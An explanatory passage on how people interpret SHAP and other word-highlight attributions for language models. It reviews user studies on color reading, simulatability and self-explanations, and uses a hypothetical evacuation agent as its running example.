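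These experiments connect internal features to the choice, but they don't trace how the words of the prompt produced those features. Bogdan and colleagues came closer to this by blocking attention to one sentence of the reasoning and measuring the effect on each later sentence. Sentences that were important in this test also tended to be important when the model rewrote the reasoning, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures the direct effect of one sentence on another, while rewriting includes effects through the sentences in between. Blocking attention may also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, much like a prompt full of underscores.

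For the building agent, a feature's activity could itself be the score. Suppose a feature is active only when the report contains both "fire" and "nearby". If strengthening it makes the agent evacuate after a report of a distant fire, and weakening it makes the agent wait when the fire is nearby, the agent probably combines the two words into one condition before it chooses. Word credits can't show this, and the interaction between the words would show only that the agent needs both, not where the model combines them. However, Fan and colleagues warn that strengthening one feature can activate others and that strengthening it too much produces nonsense, so the agent might evacuate for a reason unrelated to the feature's label.

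## What people conclude from highlighted words

Software usually shows each word's Shapley value as a color over the text rather than as a number, and readers work out for themselves what the colors mean.

### From numbers to colors

SHAP's text plot colors words red if they raise the score and blue if they lower it. A force plot above the text uses red and blue bars to show how words move the score up or down from its reference value. A separate bar plot summarizes many texts, for example by adding up the sizes of each token's credits. In SHAP's film-review example, "a" appears very important in this bar plot, partly because it is common.

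The colors over the text don't show the reference. In the smoke example, a report with "smoke" but not "spreading" would contain one red word and no blue ones. The agent would still wait, because its score would rise only from −2 to −1. The force plot shows the reference, but a reader has to know what the reference is.

Interactions between words are also hard to see. In one of SHAP's film reviews, "But" gets the largest credit, 2.49, ahead of "impressive" at 2.22. "But" follows a complaint that many of the jokes fall flat, so it probably matters because it turns away from that complaint. The red color can't show this connection. SHAP merges some neighboring words with strong joint effects into one block, but this doesn't help with words that are far apart. A block can also hide the effects of individual words. In another review, 157 tokens share a single credit of −0.086, which could mean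 that none of them matters or that strong effects cancel out.

The plot shows no margin of error either. If an analyst estimated the credits of "smoke" and "spreading" from ten random orders, there would be about a 5% chance of "spreading" coming out ahead, although its true credit is half that of "smoke". The colors would not show that the ranking was uncertain.

Some displays add a written explanation of the heatmap. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), a second model writes the explanation from an image of the heatmap and a summary of its main numbers. The explanation may be easier to read than the heatmap, but it adds no evidence about what would happen if a word changed.

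### The same color, different ratings

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read highlight colors as intended. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important a given word had been to the model. The colors were random, so any effect of the words themselves on the ratings had to come from the readers.

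Color had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but longer words also got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, probably because they cover a larger colored area. Words in long sentences got lower ratings. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones of the same color, which suggests that the ratings partly reflected people's own opinions of what should matter. A study with 25 German speakers confirmed the effects of word length and sentence length. Word length also affected the ratings when 60 other participants saw real scores from integrated gradients. Replacing the colors with bars of equal width removed the effect of word length but left most of the others.

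One participant rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7, unsure why a full stop would be important. Punctuation can influence a language model even where it would be unlikely to influence a person. In Mohammadi's flight question, the "B." that ends the instruction received the most credit. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) also found many high attribution scores on spaces and punctuation, with one indentation token scoring in the top 5% in 29.5% of its occurrences. Readers who discount such tokens may overlook what influenced the model most.

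How important a word seems to readers can also depend on the colors of its neighbors. For example, the color of "New" can change how important "York" seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated an earlier experiment with Wikipedia sentences. They analyzed ratings from 64 people who saw random colors and 36 who saw SHAP values for a fact-checking model. A word's rating sometimes moved toward its neighbor's importance and sometimes away from it. The direction depended partly on whether the two words formed a phrase, and the pattern differed between SHAP values and random colors, so it would be difficult to correct the display in advance. Coloring whole phrases would avoid part of the problem.

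### Data scientists and SHAP plots

Training in machine learning helps less than one might hope. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicts income from census data. The researchers had planted problems in the data, for example by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38. Five participants used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per input and can be plotted directly.

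Only four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age, and participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average. They still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user ran a separate test on the data, which agreed with SHAP about age, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But both results came from the same altered data, so their agreement was no evidence that the ages were right.

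In a survey of 197 data scientists, only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant in a plot for a single prediction, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. These figures combine the results for both tools. About half the participants saw plots with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs looked the most important. They trusted the model less than the others, but they found the explanations just as reasonable and were just as willing to deploy the model.

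In the study by Kaur and colleagues, SHAP users read the plots less accurately than GAM users, though the two groups looked at different models. The study used tabular data, so the percentages may not hold for text. People reading explanations of text would probably still have trouble with the axis, since a credit of 2 means little to someone who doesn't know it is measured in log-odds.

### Predicting the model's answer

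A more demanding test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do with another input, which researchers call *simulatability*. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted a model's outputs for film reviews or for records from an income table, first without explanations and then with them. In one version of the test, they saw explanations for other examples. In the other, they saw an explanation for one input and predicted the output for an altered version of it. Half of the model's outputs were wrong, so students couldn't do well just by giving the correct answer.

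Of the five methods tested, LIME was the closest to SHAP, which was not included. LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points for the tables but only 1.0 point for the reviews, where they started at about 63%. The 95% interval for the reviews runs from −8.6 to +10.6 points, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The students also saw LIME's baseline and the sum of the weights, so the lack of a reference point can't explain the weak result for text.

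One of the reviews called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model rated it positive. The altered version called the film "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", and the model rated it negative. LIME had given each of the three replaced words a weight below 0.04, with a baseline of 0.91, so a reader of those weights would not have expected the change. This is partly because LIME weights, like Shapley values, cover only the words in the original text and not a new word such as "devoid".

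Students gave LIME the highest average rating of the five methods on text, 4.8 out of 7, although it didn't clearly improve their predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings for an explanation were associated with better predictions. So asking users whether highlights are helpful is a poor substitute for testing whether the highlights improve their predictions.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers guessed whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence and saw the effect of each edit within seconds. Some saw highlights in the training rounds, while a control group didn't. Nobody saw highlights in the test rounds.

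A linear classifier adds up one weight per word. When people could see highlights based on those weights, they reversed the classifier's answer for 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% in the control group. In the test rounds, without highlights, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%, although the group that had seen the highlights still lowered the classifier's confidence more, by 8.9 points compared with 5.9.

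For BERT, highlights from LIME and integrated gradients didn't improve people's edits in the test rounds. Showing people the word weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT, along with a list of its strongest words, did improve their edits. This is probably because a word has the same weight in every review, so people could apply what they had learned to the next one. A word's LIME weight, like its Shapley value, can change from one text to another. None of the methods definitively improved people's guesses about the classifier's answer.

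### Written explanations and newer models

Recent studies mostly test explanations that a language model writes about its own answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?". People saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a modified version, first without and then with its written explanation. The test covered 50 questions with seven modifications each. The explanations made predictions more accurate, both for people and for two language models doing the same task. The weaker model gained about 31 percentage points on average, and the stronger about 15.

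The explanations in the older results were of a different kind, which may account for the apparent contradiction. A sentence can state a rule that covers new cases. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model answering that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals do. A reader can infer from this how the model would answer about starfish, but could not infer it from a highlight on "dolphins". The inference can still be wrong, since the model may not follow its own rule.

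The questions differed too. An explanation of a factual answer often contains facts that help readers answer the next question. If the model is usually right, they will then predict its answer without having learned how it works. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for such predictions, also raises this possibility. Hase and Bansal ruled it out by including as many wrong outputs as right ones. The larger gain for the weaker language model in Hong and Roth's study fits this account, though that model also had more room to improve.

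*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested how well five language models, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, could predict two Qwen models' responses to changed inputs. The predictors did no better with the Qwen models' own explanations than with the transcript alone. After training meant to improve them, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones with confident claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that its results may differ from an earlier positive result because the studies used different mixes of tasks, which could also explain why they differ from Hong and Roth's. No people took part, and neither 2026 study showed colored words, so neither overturns the older findings about highlights.

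### "Because of that word"

Suppose a display shows "smoke" in dark red with a credit of 2, and "spreading" in light red with a credit of 1. Most readers would probably conclude that the agent evacuated because of "smoke". That is true in that the agent would have waited without the word, but it would also have waited without "spreading", so the choice depended on both words equally. "Spreading" is lighter only because it adds nothing when "smoke" is absent, and the actual report contained "smoke".

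The credits support the narrower statement that "smoke" accounts for 2 of the 3 units by which the log-odds rose, compared with a report in which both words are blanked out and averaged over the two orders of restoring them. This doesn't show where the agent switches from waiting to evacuating. If the complete report had a score of 8, removing a word with a credit of 2 might not change the action. Readers can't find the switching point by studying the colors more closely, because opposite rules can produce identical credits.

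People also tend to explain things by contrast. Someone who asks why the agent evacuated today may be thinking of yesterday, when it waited after the report "Dust seen in the stairwell and spreading". They would then need a comparison between "smoke" and "dust", but the Shapley value compares "smoke" with an underscore.

### Highlights as leads to check

Highlights can still save time if the analyst uses them to decide what to test. A prompt with several hundred words allows too many edits to try by hand, and the most strongly highlighted words are a sensible place to start. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports that masking an average of about two of the highest-ranked input tokens was enough to turn a model away from a wrong output. Its scores apparently come from a method that traces the output back through the network's layers, not from Shapley values, and turning away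 from one error doesn't guarantee a correct answer. But the result shows that a short list of highlighted tokens can contain words worth changing.

When an agent has a fixed list of actions, an analyst can easily test a conclusion drawn from the highlighted words. If "stairwell" is dark red, the analyst can write down a prediction, such as "the agent will wait if the smoke is in the car park", and then give the agent a report that says the smoke is there. Writing the prediction first helps because a reader who already has an explanation involving the stairwell could easily interpret either result as support for it. Testing several rewordings is better than testing one, since Mohammadi found that the effect of "only" could reverse with the wording of the question.

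The analyst should also change a few uncolored words. Over 40% of the edits in Arora and colleagues' study were to highlighted passages, so highlights steer people's attention. In the report "Alarm test", for example, the word "alarm" affects the score although its credit is zero, and an analyst who changed only colored words would miss it.
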